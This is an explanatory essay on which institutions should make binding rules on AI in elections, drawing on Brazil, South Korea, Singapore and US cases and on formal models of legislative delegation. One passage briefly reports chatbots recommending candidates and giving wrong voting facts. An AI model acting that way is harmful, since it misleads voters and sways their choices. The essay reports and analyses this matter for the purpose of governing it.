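# Which institutions should set binding rules on AI in elections

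## The rules, the four institutions and the four tests

People first used artificial intelligence in election campaigns to make advertisements, cloned voices and doctored video. Voters have since begun to consult AI systems about how to vote. Public bodies in several countries have responded with rules on labelling and removing material, and on what an AI system may tell a voter. Four kinds of institution claim the authority to write such rules: legislatures, electoral commissions, telecom and broadcasting regulators, and courts.

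Who may decide how a chatbot answers a voter who asks whom to vote for as president? In Brazil, a court's March 2026 rule forbids AI providers from recommending or ranking candidates, even when the user asks. Where no public body has decided, the company that runs the chatbot does.

It can be hard to decide whether a chatbot has recommended a candidate. *Boca de IA* (2026), from the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro, reports how seven chatbots answered twelve questions about the Brazilian election in May 2026. Researchers used new accounts and a fresh conversation each time. Asked who would make the best president, Claude made no personal recommendation but listed the main names and their standing in the polls. ChatGPT replied that there was no objective answer, then listed contenders and some criteria for comparing them. Perplexity added odds from Polymarket, a betting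 market. None of the three told the voter whom to choose, but each put some names ahead of others, and whoever writes the rule has to decide whether that counts as a recommendation.

### Three targets

A rule on AI in elections can govern what campaigns make, what platforms and phone networks carry, or what AI systems tell voters.

Campaign material is the most familiar target of these rules. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that in January 2026, voters in one hard-fought US Senate race began to see official advertisements that AI had generated wholly or mostly. In Brazil, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) requires anyone responsible for an advertisement with synthetic content (images, audio, video or text that AI has made or altered) to label the content as fabricated or manipulated and name the technology.

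Under the same resolution, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish new synthetic content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labeled. Platforms have a separate duty to take down such content at once, on their own initiative or on a judge's order.

What a chatbot says about an election may not come from any campaign. Millions of Americans turn to AI for election information, and McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported just before the US midterms that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong. Campaigns can also try to influence the answers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found strategists publishing more material online in formats that chatbots favour, such as bullet points. A labelling rule for advertisements would not cover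 this material.

Some practices fall under all three headings. Companies now train bots to sound like a candidate and hold thousands of personalised text conversations with voters at once, as NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* describes. The campaign commissions the bot, a phone network carries its messages, and an AI system composes each reply. An electoral commission, a telecom regulator and a legislature could each plausibly claim jurisdiction.

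### The forms a rule can take

A rule is binding when breaking it carries a legal consequence, such as a fine, a removal order or disqualification. Much of what public bodies issue about AI is not binding, and the title is a poor guide to whether a document is.

| Form | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Everyone it covers, including agencies and courts | Repeal; in many countries, a court ruling that it violates the constitution |
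| Delegated regulation | A body to which a statute gives rule-making power | Everyone it covers, within the limits of the statute | The issuing body; the legislature; a court ruling that it exceeds the grant |
| Court judgment | A court deciding a dispute | The parties, and other courts where precedent counts | Appeal; a later statute |
| Interpretive guidance | An agency that enforces an existing law | Nobody by itself | Withdrawal; a court that reads the law differently |
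| Advisory | Any public body | Nobody | Withdrawal |

Delegation, the mechanism behind the second row, is a legislature's grant of rule-making power to another body within limits the legislature sets. Discretion is the range of choices that body may make without asking the legislature again. Judicial review is a court's power to set aside a law or rule for exceeding legal authority or violating rights.

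Interpretive guidance falls between the binding forms and the rest. For example, an agency might announce that an old ban on impersonating a candidate also covers cloned voices. The announcement creates no new duty, and a court may disagree with it, but a campaign that ignores it risks an enforcement case. Advisories are only requests. Voluntary pledges are not binding either, including the 2024 accord in which Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies promised to combat deceptive AI in elections.

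Brazil has the binding forms in layers. Two statutes, the Electoral Code and the elections law of 1997, give rule-making power to the Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE). Under that power, the TSE issued a resolution on election advertising in 2019 and amended it in March 2026 to tighten the rules on AI. In July the court's president issued *Portaria TSE nº 463* (2026), an order on how internet companies, including generative AI services, must draw up the compliance plans that the resolution requires. Judgments form the lowest layer. In a case in the Election Judgments collection, the TSE reinstated a fine of R$15,000 on a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024 who had posted a TikTok video in which AI-altered foreign public figures seemed to endorse the campaign. The amended resolution restricts such deepfakes (synthetic content that shows a person saying or doing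 something they did not say or do) even where the person has consented.

Each layer has to stay within the limits set by the one above it. In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, the electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser explained that a TSE resolution can spell out how a law applies but cannot create a new penalty, crime or unlawful act.

### The four institutions

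Voters choose the members of a legislature, or at least of its lower house. Legislatures pass statutes, vote budgets and often help to appoint the other rule-makers. They write the offences and penalties that prosecutors, agencies and courts apply, and by Neisser's account only they can create new ones. They do not fine campaigns or take down videos themselves. A legislature can also make its own rules hard to change. New Zealand's Parliament, for example, protects six core features of electoral law, including the minimum voting age, with a 75% voting threshold (Joseph 2021, in *Independence in Electoral Management*).

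Electoral commissions differ in how their members are chosen and in what they can do. South Korea's has nine members, of whom the president appoints three, the National Assembly selects three and the chief justice nominates three. It can demand financial documents, summon party representatives for questioning and impose fines. In Mexico the lower house elects the eleven voting members of the National Electoral Institute by a two-thirds majority, and the parties send representatives who may speak but not vote. The US Federal Election Commission (FEC) regulates campaign money. The president nominates its six members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party, and any decision needs four votes (LobbyComply Blog, 2026).

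The FEC needs a quorum of four members to act, and it has lacked one since the spring of 2025. Garrett (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, wrote that without a quorum the commission cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, although campaign finance law stays in force and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. The Senate did not fill the seats before the 2026 midterms. On 1 December a Senate committee sent two nominees to the full chamber on a party-line vote, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

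Elections are only part of the work of telecom and broadcasting regulators. Bodies such as the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and Britain's Ofcom license broadcasters and oversee phone networks, and Ofcom also oversees online platforms. The government of the day has a lot of influence over who leads them. The president nominates FCC commissioners for the Senate to confirm, and a minister appoints Ofcom's chair. Their usual sanction is a fine, which can be weaker than it looks. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue penalty orders without a jury, a decision summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). But the justices read the orders narrowly, as statements of the agency's view that do not conclusively resolve a dispute, and carriers need not pay at once, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on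 FCC Fines* (2026) reported.

At election time, an electoral body sometimes oversees broadcasting instead of the broadcasting regulator. Mexican parties have not been allowed to buy airtime since 2008, and the country's electoral institute allots their free slots across some 1,600 radio stations and 750 television channels.

Courts ordinarily wait for somebody to bring a case. Politicians, senior judges or judicial councils appoint most judges, who usually have more job protection than regulators. Judges interpret statutes, review what agencies do, and can order a party to remove material, pay or stop. Election judges in some countries can also take away an office already won. According to the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026), Justice Dias Toffoli told a regional seminar in July that Brazil's election judges may remove fraudulent content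 without waiting for a complaint, and that offenders who abuse AI would lose their mandates.

### Who runs the elections

The way a country organises its election administrators determines whether they can write rules at all. The body legally responsible for running elections is called an electoral management body (EMB). International IDEA's *Electoral Management Design* (2014), a handbook from an intergovernmental organisation, defines an EMB by its core tasks: deciding who may vote, receiving nominations, conducting the poll, and counting and tabulating the votes. The FEC does none of these, so it is not an EMB by this definition, though people often think it is.

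The handbook sorts countries into three models. Under the independent model, the EMB stands outside the executive, manages its own budget, and can typically develop election regulations within the law. India, Canada and South Africa use this model. Under the governmental model, a ministry or local authorities run the vote, as in Denmark, Singapore and the United States, and the EMB has no independent power to regulate. Under the mixed model, an independent body supervises and sometimes sets policy, while a ministry does the practical work. France, Japan and Spain use versions of it. Spain's supervising board consists of eight Supreme Court judges, plus five experts whom the parties in parliament jointly propose. Among the 217 countries and territories in the 2014 survey, 63% followed the independent model, 23% the governmental and 12% the mixed. The rest held no national elections.

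A country with a governmental EMB therefore cannot ask its election administrators to write a rule on deepfakes. Its legislature must pass one or give the power to another agency.

Brazil is one of a small group of Latin American countries, including Costa Rica, where the EMB is itself a court. Joseph treats these judicial EMBs as a variant of the independent model. According to Neisser, Brazil's system grew out of fraud under the Old Republic (1889–1930). Reformers thought legislators had too direct an interest in the results and regarded judges as more impartial, so in 1932 they created an electoral justice system that both organises elections and settles disputes over them. The TSE has seven members: three Supreme Court justices, two members of the Superior Court of Justice, and two lawyers whom the president picks from lists prepared by the Supreme Court. Nobody serves longer than four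 years. Because the TSE is both an EMB and a court, the arguments for electoral commissions and for courts partly overlap in Brazil, which makes it difficult to generalise from the Brazilian case.

### Four tests

Speed means how quickly an institution can make an enforceable rule. It should be measured from when somebody publicly documents a problem to the first day that a breach of the rule carries a legal consequence. The period does not end with an announcement or a consultation. Speed of enforcement is separate, and an institution can be quick to make rules and slow to enforce them, or the reverse. Neisser estimates that Brazil's electoral courts can take content down in an hour or two where ordinary courts might need a month, but that is the time taken to apply an existing rule.

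Expertise covers knowledge of how elections work and of how AI systems work, and institutions seldom have both. Evidence of expertise includes staff who have run a campaign or a count, and the ability to test a chatbot or tell whether a recording is synthetic. An institution that lacks these skills may be able to borrow people who have them. For example, the TSE's 2026 resolution allows electoral courts to sign agreements with universities and other bodies that have specialists in digital forensics and AI.

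Legitimacy has three parts, and an institution may have one without the others. It needs a legal mandate, meaning that a constitution or statute gives it the power it is using. It needs accountability, so that somebody can overrule, review or eventually replace it. Losers also have to accept its decisions, which lawyers tend to underrate. Joseph argues that parties may accept an unwelcome ruling more readily from a commission of party nominees, because their own people helped to make it.

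A rule-maker is captured when its decisions steadily favour a party, an incumbent or an industry over the public. One bad ruling does not prove capture, so the evidence has to include the pattern over many rulings and who appoints the members, sets the budget and hires the staff. Formal independence alone is weak evidence that a body has not been captured. Joseph separates structural independence, which exists in law, from functional independence, which shows in behaviour, and researchers have tried to measure the gap statistically. Where every party gets a seat on the commission, a government may capture it by setting up bogus parties to fill the seats.

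The tests can conflict. A body that can order a deletion within the hour loses some legitimacy because it gives the speaker little time to object. The people who know most about a company's AI system tend to work for that company, so a regulator that hires for expertise may also take on the industry's outlook. A safeguard against capture can also stop an institution from acting at all. The FEC's rules on seats and votes prevent either party from using the agency against its rival on its own votes, but they also let three members block any decision through deadlock, a tied vote that stops a commission from acting. A president can also leave the agency idle by nominating nobody. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reported that Donald Trump did this for more than nine months.

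## Why a legislature would hand the power to someone else

When Congress gave the FEC its powers, it accepted the risk that the commission would use them badly or, as has happened since 2025, would be unable to use them at all. *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power* (Stephenson 2006) collects the reasons scholars have given for taking such risks. Legislators may want experts to settle technical questions, or want someone else to take the blame for an unpopular choice. They can also win gratitude by helping constituents who have trouble with the agency. A large assembly may fail to reach a lasting agreement, and nobody can foresee every problem that will arise under a statute.

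That last reason matters a lot for AI. Brazil's legislators passed the elections law in 1997, when no campaign could clone a rival's voice, yet the TSE could still rely on that law in 2026 to write a rule on chatbots.

### Uncertainty against distance

In *Delegating Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) treat Congress's decision to delegate much like a company's decision to make a part or buy it. Congress can work out the details of a policy in its own committees, which takes time, bargaining and knowledge it may not have, or it can leave them to an agency and lose some control. Epstein and O'Halloran expect Congress to delegate more when a subject is uncertain and less when the agency's goals are far from its own.

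A simple model makes the trade-off precise. Possible outcomes lie on a line, and each actor has a preferred point on it. An actor's loss is the square of the distance between that point and the actual outcome, so one large miss hurts more than several small ones that add up to the same distance. A law sets a policy, *p*, and the outcome is *p* plus a random shock, which represents everything the lawmakers could not foresee. The shock averages zero, and its variance, σ², is the average of its square. The legislature must write the law before it sees the shock, while the agency acts afterwards.

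Call the legislature's preferred point *L* and the agency's *A*.

- If the legislature writes the rule itself, the best it can do is to set *p* = *L*. The outcome is then *L* plus the shock, and the legislature's average loss is σ².
- If it delegates, the agency sees the shock and adjusts the policy to cancel it. The outcome is *A* every time, and the legislature loses (*A* − *L*)².

The legislature delegates when (*A* − *L*)² < σ², meaning it would lose less from disagreeing with the agency than from its own ignorance. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) gives a more general version, in which the legislature compares the outcome it expects from the agency with the outcome it expects from its own best uninformed choice. In the standard models, a legislature choosing among equally capable agencies picks the one whose views are closest to its own, which political scientists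 call the ally principle.

The evidence for it is mixed. Researchers have no good measure of what an agency wants, so most of them test whether legislatures delegate less under divided government, when the executive belongs to another party. Jo reviews the main studies. Epstein and O'Halloran studied important acts of Congress since the Second World War and found less delegation under divided government. Volden studied how US states ran a welfare programme between 1935 and 1996 and found no such link. None of this work concerns election law, where divided government is an even weaker proxy for an agency's preferences because the party that holds the executive may not control an independent electoral commission.

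### When the legislature is an interested party

The model describes what suits the legislature, which may not be what the public wants. In this example, with invented numbers, the line measures how far the rules on AI favour sitting legislators. The public wants a balance, at 0. The legislature prefers +3 and might ban doctored recordings of officials but leave alone the messaging bots that well-funded incumbents can afford. An electoral commission leans towards challengers, at −4. The variance of the shock is 9.

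If the legislature writes the rule, its average loss is 9. If it delegates to this commission, it loses 49, the square of the distance from +3 to −4, so it refuses to delegate. The public loses 18 under the statute, 9 because the rule targets the wrong point and 9 because nobody can correct for the shock. It would lose 16 under the commission, so it would prefer delegation. The commission is further from the public than the legislature is, and the public does better with it only because it can respond to events.

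Changing the commission's position shows where the two sets of interests part.

| Who writes the rule | Legislature's average loss | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature, at +3 | 9 | 18 |
| Commission at −4 | 49 | 16 |
| Commission at 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Commission at +2 | 1 | 4 |
| Commission at +5 | 4 | 25 |

The legislature is indifferent about delegating to a commission that shares the public's view exactly, and a legislature at +4 would refuse. But the legislature would delegate to a commission at +5, which is worse for the public than the statute. Legislators' enthusiasm for a commission is therefore no better a sign of whether it would serve the public than their reluctance, especially if they choose its members.

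Suppose instead that the legislature sits at +1. It still refuses to delegate to the commission at −4, since it would lose 25 by delegating and 9 by writing the rule itself. But now the public also prefers the statute, losing 10 under it and 16 under the commission. An observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the legislature is at +1 or at +3, so legislators' unwillingness to delegate is weak evidence that delegation is bad for the public.

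When legislators serve their own interests in other fields, voters can punish them at the next election. Rules on campaigning affect that election. A legislature that bans satirical deepfakes of ministers a month before the vote may make voters less likely to punish its members for the ban.

The illustration makes the case for delegation look stronger than it is by putting the whole legislature at a single point. Real legislatures include an opposition whose members want the rules tilted the other way. Where a bill needs opposition votes, the statute should land closer to the middle than the governing party would like, which weakens the argument from self-interest. That argument is strongest where one party can pass election law alone.

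### Making a promise believable

Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied European regulators, described a reason for a legislature to choose a delegate that does not always agree with it. A government may want to make a promise that it will later be tempted to break, such as keeping inflation low, and people will not believe the promise while the government keeps the power to change course. Handing that power to an independent central bank makes the promise credible, but only if the bank is willing to disappoint the government. Majone likened such a body to a trustee, who manages property for somebody else's benefit and does not take orders from the person who handed it over. Mark Thatcher and Alec Stone Sweet, writing in 2002 about unelected bodies, listed credibility, expertise, efficient rule-making and avoiding blame as the main reasons to delegate.

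In elections, the promise is that the party in power will not use the rules against its opponents. A party has a selfish reason to make that promise if it may soon be out of power. If two parties sit at +3 and −3, with the same variance of 9, each loses 9 when it writes the rules and 45 when its rival does, because the rival's rule aims at a point six units away (36) and the shock adds another 9. With a neutral commission at 0, each party loses 9 whoever wins. A party with any doubt about winning the next election should therefore prefer the commission.

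When the parties are further apart, the governing party must see a higher chance of losing power before it delegates. With the parties at +4 and −4, each party's loss is 16 under the commission, still 9 if it writes the rule itself, and 73 if it is out of power. The governing party now delegates only if it puts its chance of losing power above about 11%.

So legislatures are most likely to delegate this power where control of government changes hands often. They are least likely to do so where one party expects to stay in office, although the public would gain most from delegation there. A later majority can also take the power back by repealing the statute that delegated it, unless the constitution protects the commission or changing the law requires a supermajority, such as New Zealand's 75% threshold.

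### Limits and procedures

A legislature can also delegate part of the decision. In *Statutes as Blueprints for Policymaking* (2002), a chapter of *Deliberate Discretion?*, the political scientists John Huber and Charles Shipan compare a statute to a builder's plan, which can be vague or precise and can fix either the policy or the procedure for making it. The more specific the text, the harder it is for officials to depart from what the legislative majority wanted. Their examples in *Laws, Institutions, and Policymaking Processes* (2002) include two American states that set up managed care under Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Idaho passed a short, vague law that left the design to an agency, while Texas passed a longer one that spelled out much of the system.

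To explain such differences, Huber and Shipan (2002), in *A Comparative Theory of Legislation, Discretion, and the Policymaking Process*, start from the same idea as the basic model, that legislators have more reason to write detailed law the more they disagree with officials. But legislators also need the time and staff to write it, and two chambers that disagree with each other may struggle to settle the details. A legislature with other means of control, such as a power to veto regulations, has less need for detailed law.

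*The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems* (2002) examines every bill affecting Medicaid recipients that the states enacted over two years in the mid-1990s. It finds that divided government, divided legislatures, professional legislatures and legislative vetoes all influenced how much policy detail the laws contained. Jo finds the results on divided government somewhat unclear, partly because of how the statistical analysis combined its estimates.

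Legislators who distrust a commission will want to define a deepfake precisely and list the forbidden uses, but AI changes quickly, so such detailed rules go out of date.

A looser limit can sometimes avoid this problem. If the legislature is still at +3 and the shock is either +3 or −3 with equal probability, the variance is again 9. A commission at −1 is too far away for full delegation, which would give the legislature a loss of 16. But the legislature can let the commission choose any policy of 0 or higher.

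1. When the shock is +3, the commission would like to set the policy at −4. It has to stop at 0, and the outcome is +3, just what the legislature wants.
2. When the shock is −3, the commission sets the policy at 2, which the law allows, and gets its preferred outcome of −1. The legislature loses 16.

The legislature loses 8 on average, compared with 9 if it writes the rule itself, and the public loses 5 instead of 18. Such a floor would not help with the commission at −4, because that commission would set its rule at any floor high enough to protect the legislature. The floor would in effect become a fixed rule. The ban on the TSE inventing new penalties is a limit of this general kind.

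Legislators can also control an agency through its procedures, as Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987. Monitoring officials and punishing them afterwards takes more resources than setting rules in advance about whom the agency must notify, what evidence it must consider and who may challenge its decisions. Legislators can choose rules that give an advantage to the groups they favour, and those groups then monitor the agency themselves.

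*Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* reports a test of this idea in a reform of how Medicare, the US health programme for older people, paid doctors. The agency in charge published its proposals and invited comments, and the paper found that it responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to the people the reform was meant to help. One case in health policy does not refute the theory, but it suggests that an open consultation can favour whoever has most to lose. In a consultation on election chatbots, that would probably be the AI companies and the parties. Elections add a further difficulty because the groups that legislators favour include their own campaigns, so a procedure that favours a legislator's supporters may be another way of tilting the rules.

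### Agreeing to delegate when agreement on a rule is impossible

A legislature that cannot agree on a rule may still agree on who should write it. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) models a legislature in which a bill needs more than a simple majority, so members on either side of the middle can block it. The effects of a fixed law change as the world does, a process called drift.

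Suppose the median legislator prefers an outcome of 0, and the two members whose votes a bill needs prefer −2 and +2. The current law produces 0, but before the next session a new technology will push the outcome to +1 or −1, with equal probability. If it moves to +1, the median member will want to restore 0, but the member at +2 will block the bill because +1 is closer to what that member prefers. If it moves to −1, the member at −2 will block the bill for the same reason. In both cases the legislature will leave the new outcome in place.

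Before the change, however, neither member knows which way it will go. Under a fixed law, the member at +2 expects the outcome to be one unit away half the time and three units away the other half, for an average loss of 5, measured as squared distance. An agency at 0 that can correct for the change would keep the outcome at 0, for a loss of 4. The losses are the same for the member at −2, so both will vote to delegate, and so will the median member.

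Parties will find it easiest to set up a rule-maker for AI in elections before anyone knows which side a new tool helps. Once one party has run a successful campaign with conversational bots, its members have a reason to protect them. Callander and Krehbiel expect the bargain to reduce the drift but not eliminate it, and the coalition that controls the legislative agenda can use the bargain to extract gains from the other members.

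### An agency or a court

Legislators who decide to delegate must also choose who receives the power. Stephenson compares administrative agencies with courts and finds that an agency tends to take the same political line on every issue at a given time, but to change that line when its leadership changes. Different judges tend to lean in different directions on different issues, but once courts have interpreted a statute, the interpretation tends to last.

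A cautious legislator can spread risk by delegating either to an agency, whose policy varies over time, or to the courts, whose rulings vary across issues. Suppose a statute on deceptive AI in campaigns covers automated calls, television advertisements and chatbots. An agency would probably read it strictly on all three, or loosely on all three, until the next administration reversed the policy. In the courts, a party might win on calls and lose on chatbots, then live with both results for years. A legislator who fears a permanent defeat would choose the agency, and one who fears losing everything at once would choose the courts. Consistency also matters because campaigns and platforms have to plan, and an agency provides it across issues while courts provide it over time.

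A legislature's choice between a court and an agency sometimes has little to do with risk. Stephenson notes that courts are mostly unable to write detailed regulations, so a legislature that wants a technical standard for labels may have no real alternative to an agency. Brazil's TSE is an unusual court because it writes detailed rules and its members' short terms let its positions change about as fast as an agency's.

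### Where the model breaks down

The basic model assumes that the agency sees the shock perfectly. If it sees only part of the shock, the remaining variance adds to everyone's loss. In the illustration with the commission at −4, the public lost 16 under the commission and 18 under the statute. The public is therefore better off with the statute if the commission leaves more than 2 of the 9 units of variance uncorrected. An electoral commission that knows how to run a count but cannot test a chatbot could easily leave that much. The ally principle also fails here. A legislature at +3 would lose 5 with an agency that shares its view but leaves 5 units uncorrected, and only 4 with a fully informed agency at +1.

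An agency may also lack a single goal. Jo's own model has a boss and a subordinate who want different things. The subordinate proposes a policy, and the boss can change it, but doing so takes time and effort. Suppose the boss intervenes only when the proposal is more than two units from the boss's preferred point. If the boss is at 0 and the subordinate is at +5, the subordinate will propose +2 and the boss will let it stand. A legislature that wants an outcome of 0 should therefore appoint a boss who disagrees with it, at −2, so that the subordinate proposes 0. If intervening takes a great deal of time and effort, changing the boss may make no difference. The model fits a regulator with permanent staff and a political head better than it fits the FEC, whose commissioners can block one another.

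The model also assumes that the outcomes of all policies are equally uncertain. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz 2004) showed that many results in this literature depend on that assumption, and that surprisingly few depend on legislators' dislike of risk. The assumption looks doubtful for AI rules. Brazil's ban on new synthetic content showing candidates in the last 72 hours before the vote is crude, but its drafters could predict fairly well what it would cover. A duty on platforms to take "reasonable" steps against deception would be much harder to predict. A legislature that can choose a predictable rule has less to gain from an agency's knowledge.

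The commission may fail to act. Suppose that with no rule, AI tilts the contest to +6 on average, so that the public loses 45 (36 from the tilt and 9 from the shock). If the legislature is certain to pass its statute, the public should prefer the commission only if the commission has less than about a 7% chance of failing to act. But the legislature may also fail to act. If it has only an even chance of passing a statute, the public's average loss from relying on it rises to 31.5, and the commission is the better choice even if it fails to act a little over half the time.

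## The case for legislatures

In June 2023 the Federal Election Commission voted on whether to take public comments about a rule on deepfake campaign advertisements. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, had asked it to apply an old ban on fraudulently misrepresenting candidates to AI-generated material. The commissioners split three to three along party lines, so the request failed. Evers-Hillstrom's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators’ Scrutiny* quotes Allen Dickerson, a Republican commissioner: "Instead of coming to us, they should take this up with Congress."

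Dickerson objected that the commission lacked legal authority. In Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads*, Dickerson explains that it may police only two frauds: an agent of one candidate posing as the agent of another, and someone raising money by falsely claiming to act for a campaign. On that reading, the commission could not act against a fake video that shows a rival saying something they never said. It had already asked Congress for wider powers, with Dickerson's support. Dara Lindenbaum, the Democrat who chaired the commission, voted to take comments but doubted that it had jurisdiction. Lindenbaum's doubt is better evidence for the legislatures' claim than Dickerson's, because Lindenbaum wanted the process to go ahead, while a commissioner who dislikes regulation has a motive to disclaim the power to regulate.

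### What a statute can do

As in Brazil, rule-makers elsewhere mostly have to work with the offences that legislators create. The US Federal Election Commission can decide whether to interpret broadly a misrepresentation clause that Congress wrote in the 1970s, but it cannot add a prison term for forging a rival's confession.

A statute can also bind everyone. The clause Dickerson described covers agents and fundraisers. South Korea's ban on election deepfakes opens with "no one shall" (translation by the digital rights group Open Net Korea, 2025), so it applies equally to a candidate, an anonymous supporter and the owner of a YouTube channel.

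Supporters of legislatures also argue that elected officials should decide, in public, how much satire to put at risk in order to stop a forged video the night before a vote, because that is a choice between values that expertise does not settle. Public Citizen's *Tracker* shows how public the process is, with more than 180 entries for state bills on election deepfakes and the date on which each passed, failed or was vetoed. Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills in 2024, and the state enacted a different one in 2026. Maryland's legislators rejected bills in 2024 and 2025 before they passed one. Voters who dislike the result know whom to blame and can vote them out, but they cannot vote out an FEC commissioner.

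### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea has had a national statute in force through three elections. In late 2023 the parties in its National Assembly disagreed sharply about how much AI campaigning to allow. They compromised on a complete ban for the 90 days before a vote and a duty to label deepfakes at other times, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*. The subcommittee approved the compromise unanimously. The Assembly passed the amendment on 20 December, and it came into force on 29 January 2024 (The Korea Times, 2024), 72 days before the general election.

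During the 90 days, nobody may make, edit, share, screen or post AI-generated sounds, images or video for campaigning if they are hard to tell from reality. Verfassungsblog (2024) gives the penalty as up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (about $7,500 to $37,000). The ban applies whether or not the content is false or hostile, so candidates may not campaign even with realistic AI video of themselves.

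South Korea's election commission filed its first complaint in May 2025, more than a year after the ban took effect. The accusations included ten videos on popular YouTube channels in which AI-generated newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates, according to Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. Asia News Network's *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea’s presidential election* reports that during that year's presidential campaign, police had not yet indicted anyone under the new provision, though they could also bring defamation charges.

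The first fines came in December 2025, when a local branch of the commission fined two people 5 million won each, according to MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025). The fines were below the criminal minimum and no election was within 90 days, so the two had probably broken the labelling rule. Before the local elections of June 2026, a candidate was reported to the police over a deepfake for the first time, according to the OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026).

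This thin record may mean that the ban deterred campaigns from making deepfakes, or that the authorities are missing most of them. In 2026, officials quoted in Daum's *Deepfakes, real votes* said that much of the material circulated in closed online spaces, which gives some support to the second explanation. A clip in a private group chat is much harder to find than a newsreader on a large YouTube channel.

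### Singapore's division of labour

Singapore's Parliament passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act in October 2024. From the day the government issues the writ for an election until the polls close, the Act bans publishing online election advertising that uses digitally generated or altered content to realistically show a candidate saying or doing something they did not. The ban applies whether the content portrays the candidate favorably or unfavorably. In the 2025 general election, it was in force for 18 days.

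Parliament left individual cases to the Returning Officer, the official who conducts the election. The officer may order a person, platform or internet provider to take down or block content. A social media company that disobeys risks a fine of up to S$1 million, and anyone else risks a fine of up to S$1,000, a year in prison or both. Candidates can ask the officer to review a clip, but they commit an offence if they knowingly make a false declaration about it.

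This delegation is narrow because the statute sets the policy and the official decides only whether a given clip falls under it. It also addresses a weakness of parliamentary systems, where the legislature dissolves before a general election and so cannot respond to new tactics during the campaign.

### Thirty-one American states

By June 2026, 31 American states had enacted laws on election deepfakes, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Only five states had such a law before 2024, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Courts have permanently blocked the laws in California and Hawaii, which left 29 in effect in August, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s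 AI campaign ad law* (2026) reports that in September a federal judge also stopped Montana from applying its law to a former legislator and a political committee.

Of the 31 laws, 28 require disclosure and three, in Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, ban some deepfakes even if they are labeled. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts Oregon as a fourth ban, but Oregon's officials treat their law as a disclosure rule. Most of the laws with a time limit apply for 90 days before an election. Texas's applies for 30 days, and Maryland's applies all year.

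Louisiana and Maryland, which both legislated in 2026, show how much the two types differ. An advertisement in Louisiana can falsely depict a candidate for state or local office only if it carries a clear warning about AI. If the warning is missing and the fake damages a reputation or deceives voters, whoever is responsible can face up to two years in prison and a $2,000 fine. In Maryland a label is no defence, but the state must prove that the accused knowingly or recklessly used a deepfake to produce materially false information, with an aim such as influencing a vote, and that this harmed a voter or a ballot petition or was meant to. A conviction can bring five years in prison.

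Disclosure rules are easier to pass but may achieve less. The Kansas Press Association article describes two experiments with 7,579 Americans, in which warning labels on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the claims. But labels that only identified the content as AI-generated did little to change people's willingness to share it. Michigan's law requires disclosure. In June 2026, Aric Nesbitt, a Republican candidate for governor, released an AI-generated video of himself driving a tractor towards the fallen Democratic governor. An AI version of the state's Democratic attorney general read out the legal notice at the end (Hermani 2026, *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*).

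Enforcement has been rare and late. Texas passed its ban in 2019, and in September 2026 Vikki Goodwin, a Democratic candidate, filed a criminal complaint under it against her Republican opponent, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick (Walker 2026, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*). Patrick's advertisements showed Goodwin at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". She argued that the ban's 30-day period should be counted back from the start of early voting, not from election day. Patrick's campaign called the video an obvious parody and later removed it.

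Oregon's 2024 AI disclosure law for elections had its first test in 2026, when the state opened two investigations. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes one of them, into unlabelled videos by Jonathan Lockwood, a losing congressional candidate. One video shows the governor with glowing red eyes, tormenting children. The law covers only depictions that a reasonable person would believe are real, and Lockwood argued that nobody would believe his were. Officials received a complaint on 15 May, days before the primary, and the investigation was still open in August, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026).

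*AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes a complaint that New York's Democratic Party made in August about an unlabelled advertisement by the Republican candidate for governor. A Colorado case over a deepfake of a state senator had reached court by October, and CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* treated it as a precedent. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI, and about seven in ten did not disclose it. Many of the undisclosed advertisements may have been lawful, since the count includes harmless uses of AI and some states require no disclosure.

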